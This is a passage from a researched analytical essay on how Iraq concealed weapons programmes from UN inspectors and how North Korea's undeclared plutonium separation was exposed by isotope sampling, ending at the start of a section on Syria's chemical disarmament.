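Iraqi officials had falsely described the magnets as scientific instruments and the main enrichment plant as a transformer testing site. They gradually abandoned these stories. During 1991 they also admitted to plans for a centrifuge plant and to nuclear weapons research at Al-Atheer, each time after inspectors had presented evidence.

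Iraq kept hiding the centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, later recalled stripping the building to its studs, removing the topsoil and putting up a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

Documents were harder to explain away. On 24 September 1991, inspectors in a Baghdad building found papers and microfilm on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the car park for four days and said they could leave only without the documents. Iraq then gave in, and the inspectors left with the documents. At Al-Atheer, inspectors told Iraq it could either explain the site's purpose better or lose eight buildings. Saddam let them demolish the buildings.

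Iraq would declare too little, inspectors would find something it had left out, and Iraq would make another partial admission that it described as complete. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat". Tucker observes that Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because its officials worked out what the inspectors knew and told them that. Each time inspectors produced evidence to force an admission, they also showed Iraq how much it could still hide, so UNSCOM and the IAEA eventually stopped revealing everything they knew.

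### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

The confrontation over the magnets also persuaded the committee that hiding so much was dangerous. In late June 1991, it decided to destroy many of the hidden weapons without telling the inspectors, although resolution 687 required international supervision. Soldiers blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert and melted down other equipment.

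According to an UNSCOM briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and held back 85, about 64 percent of the total. It declared 30 "special" warheads, designed for chemical or biological agents, and held back 45. It also held back all of its biological weapons.

In March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons, Iraq admitted to the secret destruction. It thus conceded that it had kept missiles and chemical weapons, but claimed that they no longer existed. It still denied the biological programme, and it concealed that soldiers had saved some missile production equipment from the destruction. An officer in the Special Republican Guard, a unit that protected Saddam, had hidden it at a private villa near Baghdad.

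The claim that Iraq had destroyed the weapons was largely true, but Iraq had no records to prove it. It later explained that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". It also scattered unrelated parts where it had blown up warheads, so that inspectors would think they had accounted for everything.

Iraq also lied about dates. It said that it had destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991 and took inspectors to the spot. UNSCOM marked the area with crosses visible from the air, then checked photographs taken at the time of the supposed destruction, which showed no such activity. Iraq changed the date to October 1991 only after this check, having coached witnesses for six years to support the earlier date. UNSCOM never learned why Iraq had lied, but the reason may have been to avoid admitting that it still had launchers months after it had supposedly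 disarmed.

Inspectors tried to settle such questions with a material balance. They added up what Iraq had made and imported, then subtracted what it had used in war, lost or destroyed. Anything left over was either still in Iraq or missing from the records. The method worked well for the 45 special warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, because inspectors could dig up and count the remains. By October 1998, UNSCOM had accounted for at least 43 of them. The method worked less well for R-400 aerial bombs. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of these itself, but about 500 were in such a state that inspectors couldn't confirm the number.

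### Monitoring and the missing growth medium

Iraq's next large concession was to accept long-term monitoring. For two years it had refused to recognise resolution 715, which allowed inspectors to keep checking that it did not rebuild its programmes. It accepted the resolution on 26 November 1993. No discovery had forced it to do so, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later concluded that Iraq had hoped sanctions would be lifted immediately.

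Iraq eventually let inspectors monitor more than 300 sites, with resident teams in Baghdad and cameras in many factories. But it still hid its biological weapons programme, and sanctions stayed in place. In October 1994, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief, but he pulled them back without getting any.

UNSCOM was meanwhile learning about the biological programme from companies that had sold supplies to Iraq before the war. Their records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, a nutrient used to grow bacteria. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons, leaving 17 unexplained. Iraqi officials said that the rest had gone to four regional clinics for testing patients' samples, and that rioters had burned down all four.

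Tucker describes how the inspectors tested this story. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of diagnostic medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them about 85 years. The imported medium did not include the types that hospitals use most, but it was suitable for growing anthrax. It also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, but hospitals buy packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening.

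UNSCOM found other inconsistencies in Iraq's declarations. Iraq claimed that only ten scientists had worked on defensive biological research, but its list had senior officials and technical staff with no middle managers between them. UNSCOM inferred that Iraq was hiding names, and eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. At the Al Hakam factory, which supposedly made a bacterial pesticide, a dryer could produce particles that were too fine to settle on crops but the right size to hang in the air and enter people's lungs.

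This evidence gave inspectors a strong circumstantial case, though they had not found a single weapon. In a recorded meeting in May 1995, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Saddam that UNSCOM's latest report had frustrated Russia and France, the countries that could do most to end the sanctions, because it left a gap they could not defend. Aziz recommended admitting to a past biological programme. Kamel warned against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and suggested asking specialists how to "close" the matter of the 17 tons.

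In July 1995, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that matched UNSCOM's evidence, but it denied having filled any weapons.

### Hussein Kamel changes sides

On 7 August 1995, Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told inspectors and American intelligence officers about the programmes he had run. He revealed that Iraq had produced biological warheads for missiles and that, after invading Kuwait, it had tried to build a nuclear weapon within six months. Tucker suggests that UNSCOM's discoveries may have contributed to his defection by exposing senior officials as liars and creating tension within the regime.

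The government didn't know how much Kamel would say. On 14 August, the official in charge of dealing with inspectors listed the secrets Kamel knew and noted which ones Iraq had already declared. Iraq then made new admissions about these secrets. Officials also moved boxes of documents to a chicken farm that Kamel owned and hinted that inspectors should look there, so that he would seem to have hidden the documents. The inspectors collected 150 crates of papers, photographs, computer disks and equipment.

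The handover was Iraq's largest disclosure, but it was incomplete. UNSCOM's final report says aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had been removed from the farm shortly beforehand. The crates contained nothing from the Ministry of Defence and nothing on the production techniques Iraq had mastered. The CIA later judged, partly from captured documents, that the handover had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. UNSCOM had reasons to doubt this at the time, as it had discovered that same year that Iraq was importing gyroscopes for long-range missiles.

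UNSCOM also had to revise conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. It had found Iraq compliant in some areas largely because it took Iraq's declarations at face value. Iraq's admissions made its later statements harder to believe, and observers who now thought the inspectors easier to deceive had reason to give Iraq less credit when inspections found no violations.

### Searching the organisations that guarded Saddam

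After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM wanted to know who had done the hiding, so that it could look for anything they still had. The evidence pointed to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. These organisations also protected Saddam, so their bases were among the most sensitive places in the country.

In March 1996, Iraqi officials kept an inspection team out of a Baghdad ministry for 18 hours. UNSCOM's deputy chairman conceded that any incriminating papers had probably gone by the time the team entered. In June, Iraq declared five guard bases off limits. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, then agreed with Aziz that Iraq would allow access to every site and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. According to the Washington Institute, an American policy institute, Iraqi officials later often blocked inspections by calling the sites "presidential areas".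 A further agreement in February 1998 opened eight presidential sites, on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors.

These arrangements got inspectors into places that Iraq had closed, but they also gave Iraq time to prepare. Inspectors regularly found missing files, cleared rooms and wiped computers. Aerial photographs showed convoys leaving guard bases while inspectors waited outside other sites. UNSCOM took the convoys as evidence of continued concealment, but bodyguards might also move files and vehicles to protect the president's routines, and the two would look much the same from the air. In its final report, UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq's resistance at these sites was "in some ways understandable".

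Iraq had some reason to fear spying. UNSCOM depended on other governments for intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane and chose which satellite photographs to share. A defence of UNSCOM published by the Washington Institute says that it properly accepted information from any UN member, including Israel, and did its own analysis. It also rejects an allegation that an American inspector had mishandled secret material passed to Israel.

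Using UNSCOM to collect intelligence for a government's own purposes was more damaging. In January 1999, American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had done this, partly by having a UN team place spy devices in Iraq. A record of which guards moved which vehicles might lead inspectors to hidden documents, but it might also help someone find and kill Saddam. Coe and Vaynman's security problem was acute because inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how Iraq protected its president.

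### The end of inspections

In June 1998, Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus as UNSCOM's chairman, told the Security Council that full cooperation should make it possible to resolve the remaining issues (Butler 1998, *Report by the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission*). During his talks in Baghdad that month, Iraq refused to discuss VX, missile propellant or its concealment activities, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*.

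A month later, inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical bombs Iraq had used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and never gave it back, but the inspectors had noted some of the figures. Iraq had apparently dropped about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared. Overstating the number used understates the number that should remain, so UNSCOM now had about 6,000 more bombs to account for, though it had no direct evidence that any of them still existed.

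In August, Iraq argued that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had prohibited weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had the duty to disclose because it controlled the most important information. The rule was reasonable for a government that had lied for years, but it required Iraq to produce records, and Iraq said it had made none for much of the secret destruction.

Iraq announced on 5 August that it would stop cooperating. The inspectors' final departures were more complicated than the expulsion people often describe. The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Executive Chairman of UNSCOM* (1998) records that Butler's staff left on 11 November on a "strong recommendation" from the United States, in an increasingly hostile atmosphere. Iraq promised to resume cooperation when threatened with air strikes, but soon broke its promise. The inspectors left again on 16 December,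 and American and British aircraft began bombing the next day.

The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the 2003 war, lists some of the items UNSCOM could not account for, including about 16,000 unfilled munitions, 550 shells filled with mustard agent, and around 4,000 tons of chemicals used to make such agents. Iraq said it had lost the 550 shells soon after the Gulf War and that their contents would have decayed. In 1998, inspectors tested a dozen similar shells from a former storage site and found the mustard agent still 94 to 97 percent pure. Any of the missing shells that still existed would therefore have been dangerous, but the test could not show whether any did.

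### What remained in 2003

UNSCOM's successor had inspectors in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when an American-led coalition invaded. The coalition then formed the Iraq Survey Group to search for the missing weapons, but the group found no militarily significant stockpiles. *Regime Strategic Intent*, one volume of the group's report, concludes that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Between 2004 and 2011, American forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions, but these were left over from the 1980s.

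The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. So Iraq could have been concealing an intention as well as its past, though the evidence for the intention is weaker. The group found no written plan or planning staff, and relied heavily on what captured officials said they had understood Saddam to want. Many of these officials were evasive because they feared prosecution, though others incriminated themselves.

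### Why Iraq behaved as if it were hiding weapons

After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had obstructed inspectors so that his enemies, Iran in particular, would suspect he still had chemical weapons. Scholars call this explanation "deterrence by doubt". It is plausible because senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as their main enemy in the region, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s.

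Pauly finds no new evidence in the captured records that Saddam was bluffing Iran. Saddam was secretive about his reasons even with his advisers, so their silence doesn't rule out a bluff. Iraq's behaviour is a better argument against one, because a government that wanted to preserve doubt would not have handed over 150 crates of documents and then demanded a certificate of disarmament. Saddam told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw," in a meeting shortly before the 1998 bombing.

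The political scientist Gregory Koblentz attributes Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s to Saddam's concern for his own safety. The timing fits, since the worst disputes over access began when UNSCOM turned its attention to his guards. Saddam had reason to worry, because the CIA was supporting plots against him at the time. This explains the obstruction at the palaces well, but it does much less to explain why Iraq hid magnets, missiles and biological weapons in 1991, when it still had them and had barely met the inspectors.

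In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the dilemma that Iraq's earlier lies had created. Revealing more would prove that Iraq had been lying and probably wouldn't end sanctions, but denying everything would keep them in place too. She adds that Saddam had trouble controlling the officials who had to carry out his decisions. Some feared that disclosing a secret would anger him even when he had authorised it. In a talk on the months before the 2003 war, she argues that the regime found it much harder to make subordinates cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. Iraq could therefore look uncooperative even when the order to cooperate was sincere.

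Pauly thinks this account puts too much blame on Baghdad. In his view, a threat works only if the target believes complying will stop the punishment, and the United States never convinced Saddam of that. He calls this the assurance dilemma. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans "everything" and received nothing. Saddam later described his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said publicly that she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

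Kamel's defection tests Pauly's argument. If Iraqi leaders stayed silent because new revelations would bring more punishment, they should have spoken more freely about secrets that Kamel had already exposed, and they did. But in 2002 Saddam let inspectors return although he had no more reason than before to expect relief, and Pauly says his theory fails in this case.

The 1991 recording also supports Pauly less than it appears to. Saddam may have meant that he had given up his weapons by destroying them, but Iraq had hidden the destruction, and the Americans could hardly reward a concession they didn't know about. Iraq's secrecy had helped create the hostility that Saddam took as proof that honesty would not be rewarded.

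Each explanation seems to fit a different period. In 1991, Iraq hid weapons it hoped to keep. From then until 1995, it hid the history of weapons it had mostly destroyed, because it expected the truth to prolong the sanctions. After that, it had less to reveal and less hope of a reward, and the inspectors were getting closer to the men who guarded Saddam. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered at any given time, and several could have operated at once.

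### Real lies and a false alarm

The inspections exposed an enrichment programme, a biological weapons programme and a large hidden missile force. They also helped frighten Iraq into destroying weapons it had meant to keep. A state hiding weapons from UNSCOM had good reason to fear detection, even though suppliers, satellites and a defector revealed much of what came to light.

The gaps left in 1998 in the accounting for Iraq's weapons were poor evidence that it still had any. Braut-Hegghammer (2004) points out in *Disarming Iraq* that any attempt to account for weapons across a whole country would probably leave some questions open. But several governments remembered Iraq's earlier deception, so they were reasonably suspicious and treated the missing shells and chemicals as a sign of what it intended.

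Iraq's attempts to avoid suspicion could increase it. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site to be cleaned before inspectors arrived. He cited them as evidence that Iraq was covering up existing weapons programmes. But Iraqi records indicate that the officials were afraid inspectors would find residue from a long-dead programme and mistake it for a current one, according to War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*.

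## North Korea: opening declared sites and being caught by measurements

North Korea accepted inspectors on much narrower terms than Iraq did, and at first cooperated better. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear plants to the IAEA, showed officials around them and let inspectors take samples. By July, laboratory analysis of the samples had begun to contradict the declaration.

### Six years without inspectors

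North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, relays widespread reports that the Soviet Union had made joining a condition for supplying nuclear power stations, which never arrived. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force. North Korea tried to attach political conditions, and the agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late.

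Until then, the IAEA could inspect only a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small experimental assembly, under a 1977 agreement. Meanwhile, North Korea had built its own reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. The reactor started up in 1986 and generated only 5 megawatts of electricity, but *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) estimates that it could make enough plutonium for about one nuclear weapon a year. Around 1987, North Korea began building a plant nearby to extract plutonium from used fuel, a process known as reprocessing.

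The delay therefore gave North Korea about six years in which no outsider recorded what went into the reactor or came out. When inspectors arrived, they had to reconstruct that history from the traces that remained.

### What North Korea declared

North Korea was surprisingly forthcoming about buildings in its initial report of 4 May 1992. The report listed the small reactor, a fuel factory, the reprocessing plant (which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory), and two much larger reactors under construction. Fischer calculates that one of the larger reactors could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, toured the sites that May. North Korea also gave IAEA officials a standing invitation to visit any site in the country, including sites missing from the report.

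North Korea declared very little about its past plutonium production. It said it had separated plutonium at the Radiochemical Laboratory only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the small reactor. Blix called the declared amount "a small quantity" in his April 1993 briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). Fischer's history, also published by the IAEA, puts it at less than 100 grams, while a bomb needs several kilograms.

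North Korean officials mentioned one earlier experiment, which had yielded a few grams in the 1970s. Blix asked whether they had run a pilot plant between that experiment and the Radiochemical Laboratory. They said they had gone straight to building the laboratory.

North Korea probably had little choice but to declare the laboratory. Newspapers had reported in 1989 that a long, narrow building at Yongbyon looked like a reprocessing plant, so omitting it would have aroused immediate suspicion. But declaring it gave inspectors access to the rooms where any undeclared reprocessing would have left residue.

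### Matching the plutonium to its waste

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons. This first produces plutonium-239, the isotope weapon designers want. Some of it then absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, and some of that becomes plutonium-241. The longer and more intensely a reactor irradiates its fuel, the larger the share of these heavier isotopes.

Extracting the plutonium from one batch of dissolved fuel is called a campaign. The chemical separation is never perfect, so a little plutonium stays in the waste. Plutonium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plutonium in a campaign's waste should have the same mix of isotopes as the product. For example, if 5 percent of the product is plutonium-240, about 5 percent of the plutonium in the waste should be too.

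Inspectors sampled the product and the waste, and wiped cloths inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples. Albright reports that the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the declared product.

Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match. If both were genuine, there had to be other waste that matched the plutonium and other plutonium that matched the waste.

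The analysts also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea said. More irradiation makes more plutonium, so this again suggested the declared total was too low.

### Dating the separations

The samples also held evidence of when North Korea had separated the plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into another element, americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so purified plutonium starts with almost none and gradually accumulates more. Ignoring the americium's own decay, which is far slower, the ratio after t years is

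americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

One year after separation, there are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms, rising to about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. The ratio does not depend on how much plutonium is present, so a trace on a cloth is enough to measure it. But the trace must come from the end of the process, because the americium removed earlier goes into the waste.

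If North Korea had run only one campaign, in the spring of 1990, all the glove-box residues should have had a ratio of about 11 to 100 by the summer of 1992. But they appeared to differ in age. According to Albright, the IAEA's analyses pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. IPPNW (2023) puts the number at three or more. In public, Blix said only that there seemed to have been "several".

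North Korea denied this. It said waste from its 1970s experiment had become mixed with newer waste, which could explain why the waste did not match the product. But mixing could not explain the glove-box residue from 1991, because adding older plutonium makes a residue look older. North Korea also said the IAEA had failed to allow for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor, if true, could explain a few discrepancies. They could find no such explanation for others, especially the glove-box measurements.

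### Grams or kilograms

The measurements gave strong evidence that North Korea had reprocessed fuel more than once and had undeclared plutonium. They could not show how much, because a gram and a kilogram from the same batch have the same isotope ratios. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not determine whether the amount was "grams or kilograms".

IAEA inspectors considered two scenarios. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet-supplied research reactor than it admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium. Or it might have taken many more rods from its own reactor and extracted several kilograms. North Korea insisted that nearly all of that reactor's first load of fuel was still inside.

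Estimates that North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb drew on other evidence as well. In 1993 a CIA assessment that North Korea might have enough for one or two weapons leaked to the press. Albright combined intelligence with the inspection findings and put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms. He warned that such figures might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated North Korea's supply. Observers in 1993 could therefore be fairly confident that the declaration was wrong, even if their estimates of the undeclared plutonium differed by a factor of several hundred.

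### The two waste sites

The amount of waste could help narrow this range. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 13 kilograms would leave 2,600 cubic metres, roughly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool, while 30 grams would leave only 6.

In the autumn of 1992, the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. One was a building about 50 metres long, a short distance east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, and trenches that might have held pipes ran between the building and the laboratory. In later pictures, soil covered the lower storey.

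IAEA officials had gone inside at North Korea's invitation on 14 September, before they received the photographs. They saw a one-storey building containing some military equipment, and they had no instruments that could have detected a basement.

The other site was in the open, across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. Its layout was typical of waste sites for Soviet-supplied research reactors, a layout the IAEA knew from a similar site in Iraq. Somebody had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. The declared store was new and almost unused.

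Accounts differ on when North Korea disguised the sites. An American official told Albright it happened shortly before inspections began. Blix said workers covered the outdoor site in the autumn of 1992, after the inspectors had begun asking about the mismatched samples. If Blix was right, the landscaping may have been a response to their questions.

### The special inspection request

The IAEA first tried to get into the two sites informally. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, Blix asked North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, to let officials visit the sites under the standing invitation and take samples. The North Koreans replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but they didn't refuse outright. They later objected to the visits, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party.

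The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the agency's answer to both objections. A military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it held nuclear waste, and the agency was willing to discuss ways to protect military secrets. The agency also could not ignore a third party's photographs of what looked like the missing waste, because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. The order of events supports this second answer, since the mismatches between the samples and the declaration emerged in July and the photographs arrived in the autumn.

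On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA to seek access to additional places if information from the state and from routine inspections was inadequate, but the agency had never used this power at an undeclared site. Choi came to Vienna for talks but offered no access. On 25 February, the Board of Governors saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and called on North Korea to open both sites.

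On 10 March, North Korea said it could not consider receiving inspectors because a joint American and South Korean military exercise, Team Spirit, had put it in a "state of semi-war". Two days later it gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

### Pyongyang's account

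In its withdrawal statement, North Korea said it had joined the treaty to remove the American nuclear threat, and had accepted inspections on the understanding that the treaty's sponsors would not keep nuclear weapons in Korea or threaten the North with them. The United States had now resumed Team Spirit, which North Korea regarded as a rehearsal for nuclear war. North Korea also accused the United States of fabricating intelligence about the two sites, and the IAEA of ignoring its demand for inspections of American bases in South Korea.

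The statement also said that if North Korea opened one military site, the United States would demand another, until North Korea had exposed them all. This is the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. An honest government in North Korea's position might have worried about it too, because the Korean War had ended in an armistice without a peace treaty and the photographs came from North Korea's main enemy.

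But the fear of spying does not explain the sample results, which came from a plant North Korea had opened to inspectors. Nor does it explain why a military warehouse would need a buried lower floor next to a reprocessing plant. The IAEA had offered to take samples under restrictions that protected any military equipment, and North Korea turned down the offer.

### Why accept inspection at all?

North Korea's leaders left no public record of their deliberations comparable to Saddam's recordings, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from their actions. The timing fits a desire for diplomatic and security gains. The IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992) records that the Board approved the text on 12 September 1991, more than four months before North Korea signed it. During those months, the United States announced that it was withdrawing its tactical nuclear weapons from abroad,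 South Korea declared that none remained on its soil, and the two allies suspended their Team Spirit exercise. In terms of the acceptance model, North Korea received much of its benefit before the first inspector arrived. An honest government would have wanted these concessions too, so outsiders could learn little from North Korea's acceptance about what it was hiding.

North Korea may also have expected inspectors to keep to the declared sites, as routine safeguards inspectors normally did. Its later claim that the special inspection lay outside the IAEA's authority fits this expectation, though a government caught hiding something would probably have made the same claim anyway. The standing invitation fits less well, because North Korea had no need to offer other sites if it expected checks only at declared ones. Perhaps it thought a guided visit without instruments was safe, as turned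 out to be the case in September 1992.

The evidence better supports the view that North Korea underestimated what laboratories could detect. When inspectors asked for samples of highly radioactive waste, technicians had to improvise a way of reaching it, and North Korean officials later said that some of the technicians had received excessive doses of radiation. Had the government understood what the waste could reveal, it could have refused on safety grounds. It also had little experience by which to judge the risk of being caught. The IAEA had been improving its methods since it failed to detect Iraq's secret programme, and Blix credited the North Korean findings partly to those improvements.

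North Korea's cooperation over samples has other possible explanations. The technicians may not have known what their superiors had left out of the declaration, or the leadership may have judged that refusing samples would look worse than providing them. Still, the change in behaviour is easier to explain if North Korea misjudged the chance of detection, since it cooperated while samples seemed harmless and became obstructive once it learned what they had revealed. It let inspectors in because it hoped for concessions, and it probably let them take the samples that exposed it because it underestimated what laboratories could detect.

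### Selling access in small pieces

On 11 June 1993, North Korea agreed with the United States to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect. It then said that its "unique" position required it to allow only the inspection needed to preserve "continuity of safeguards". In practice, inspectors could service cameras and seals but not carry out many of the checks its safeguards agreement required. In August, North Korea said it would admit a team only to replace tapes and batteries. In September, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), it demanded that the agency admit its "injustice and partiality", apologise and rescind its resolutions.

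By December 1993, Blix was telling the Board that the remaining safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared plants. North Korea had kept the cameras and seals in place but made them much less useful. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) reports that when inspectors returned to the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, some seals were broken and the cameras had stopped working for periods. The inspectors could not rely on either to tell whether the plant had operated over the previous year. They needed radiation measurements and fresh samples, which showed no sign of recent reprocessing. North Korea at first blocked some of this work, although it had agreed to it in February.

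North Korea later allowed some of the blocked checks as a "special exception", citing progress in its talks with the United States. The IAEA objected to linking inspections to these talks, but North Korea kept doing so, which let it withhold visits and offer them again later.

### The fuel in the reactor

The fuel in North Korea's small reactor still offered one good way to check its account of the past. North Korea claimed that this fuel was the original load from 1986. If so, the rods should have accumulated about eight years' worth of irradiation by 1994. If North Korea had secretly replaced many of them to extract plutonium, the newer rods would show less.

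A rod's position also matters, because neutrons are denser in some parts of a reactor than in others. The IAEA therefore wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions as the reactor was unloaded and measure them later. It had told North Korea this in February 1993.

North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor in May 1994 without the safeguards the IAEA had requested. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods after moving them to a storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been. North Korea had said the unloading would take two months, but it had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May, using a new machine and, according to an IAEA official, crews working around the clock. On 2 June, the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

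North Korea gave up some of its credibility to keep its history unclear. If the fuel was the original load, proper measurements would have cleared the country of the most serious suspicion, so its refusal to allow them looks incriminating. But the refusal isn't proof, because a government seeking concessions for giving up its nuclear programme might also find it useful to leave others guessing whether it already had a bomb.

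The unloaded fuel could also supply plutonium for weapons. Albright estimated that it contained 17 to 33 kilograms, with a best estimate of 25, or enough for four or five weapons. The United States sought UN sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. In mid-June, former US president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and met the country's leader, Kim Il Sung. North Korea then agreed to freeze the programme while negotiations continued.

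### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop operating the small reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory and the fuel factory, stop building its two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle them all. In return, a consortium organised by the United States would build two modern power reactors for about 4 billion dollars, and the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil in the meantime. Both governments also promised to ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations.

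The IAEA would monitor the frozen plants, but North Korea did not have to let it verify the 1992 declaration until builders had completed a significant part of the new reactors. At that point, before receiving key nuclear components, North Korea would have to take whatever steps the IAEA considered necessary to check its past production. Fischer explains that inspectors would therefore have to wait at least five to seven years to enter the two waste sites.

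Fischer describes this as a deliberate choice. The United States could accept uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further production. Critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done. But nobody offered a credible alternative, and the freeze stopped known plants that could have produced far more plutonium than the highest estimates of the missing amount.

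The terms gave the United States good information about the listed plants and almost none about the rest of the country. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, notes that inspectors could work only at Yongbyon and at an unfinished reactor in Taechon. North Korea had informally agreed not to build other nuclear facilities, but nobody had the right to check. Its real compliance at the frozen plants therefore did not rule out a secret programme elsewhere.

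### How inspections ended

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years. The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea without settling the main questions. In 2000 it estimated that checking the initial report would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a plan for doing so.

In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework had no specific provisions for finding undeclared enrichment plants. The consortium suspended oil deliveries, and North Korea ended the freeze. On 22 December it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out. The IAEA never managed to verify the 1992 declaration.

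North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It readmitted inspectors in 2007 to monitor another freeze of the same five plants, then ended all cooperation in April 2009. Since then the IAEA has followed the country's nuclear programme through satellite images and public sources.

The agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" during a visit to Seoul in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). In a report dated 28 August, the agency described a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges (Reuters, *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*). Grossi told the Board in November that North Korea had, by late October, finished the outside of another extension to its original enrichment plant there (ABC News, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium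 enrichment facility*, 2026). The EU (2026) noted in September that the small reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory that inspectors sampled in 1992 were still operating.

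## Syria: giving up a declared arsenal and keeping part of it

Unlike North Korea, Syria gave up what it had declared, letting foreign governments remove all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of weapons chemicals by June 2014. But it kept weapons it had not declared, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and files to the inspectors, giving them a rare chance to check the old government's declaration.

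### The bargain after Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an agricultural belt around Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, recounts that Russia, Assad's ally, then worked out an alternative with the Americans in which Syria would join the OPCW, disclose its chemical weapons and hand them over.

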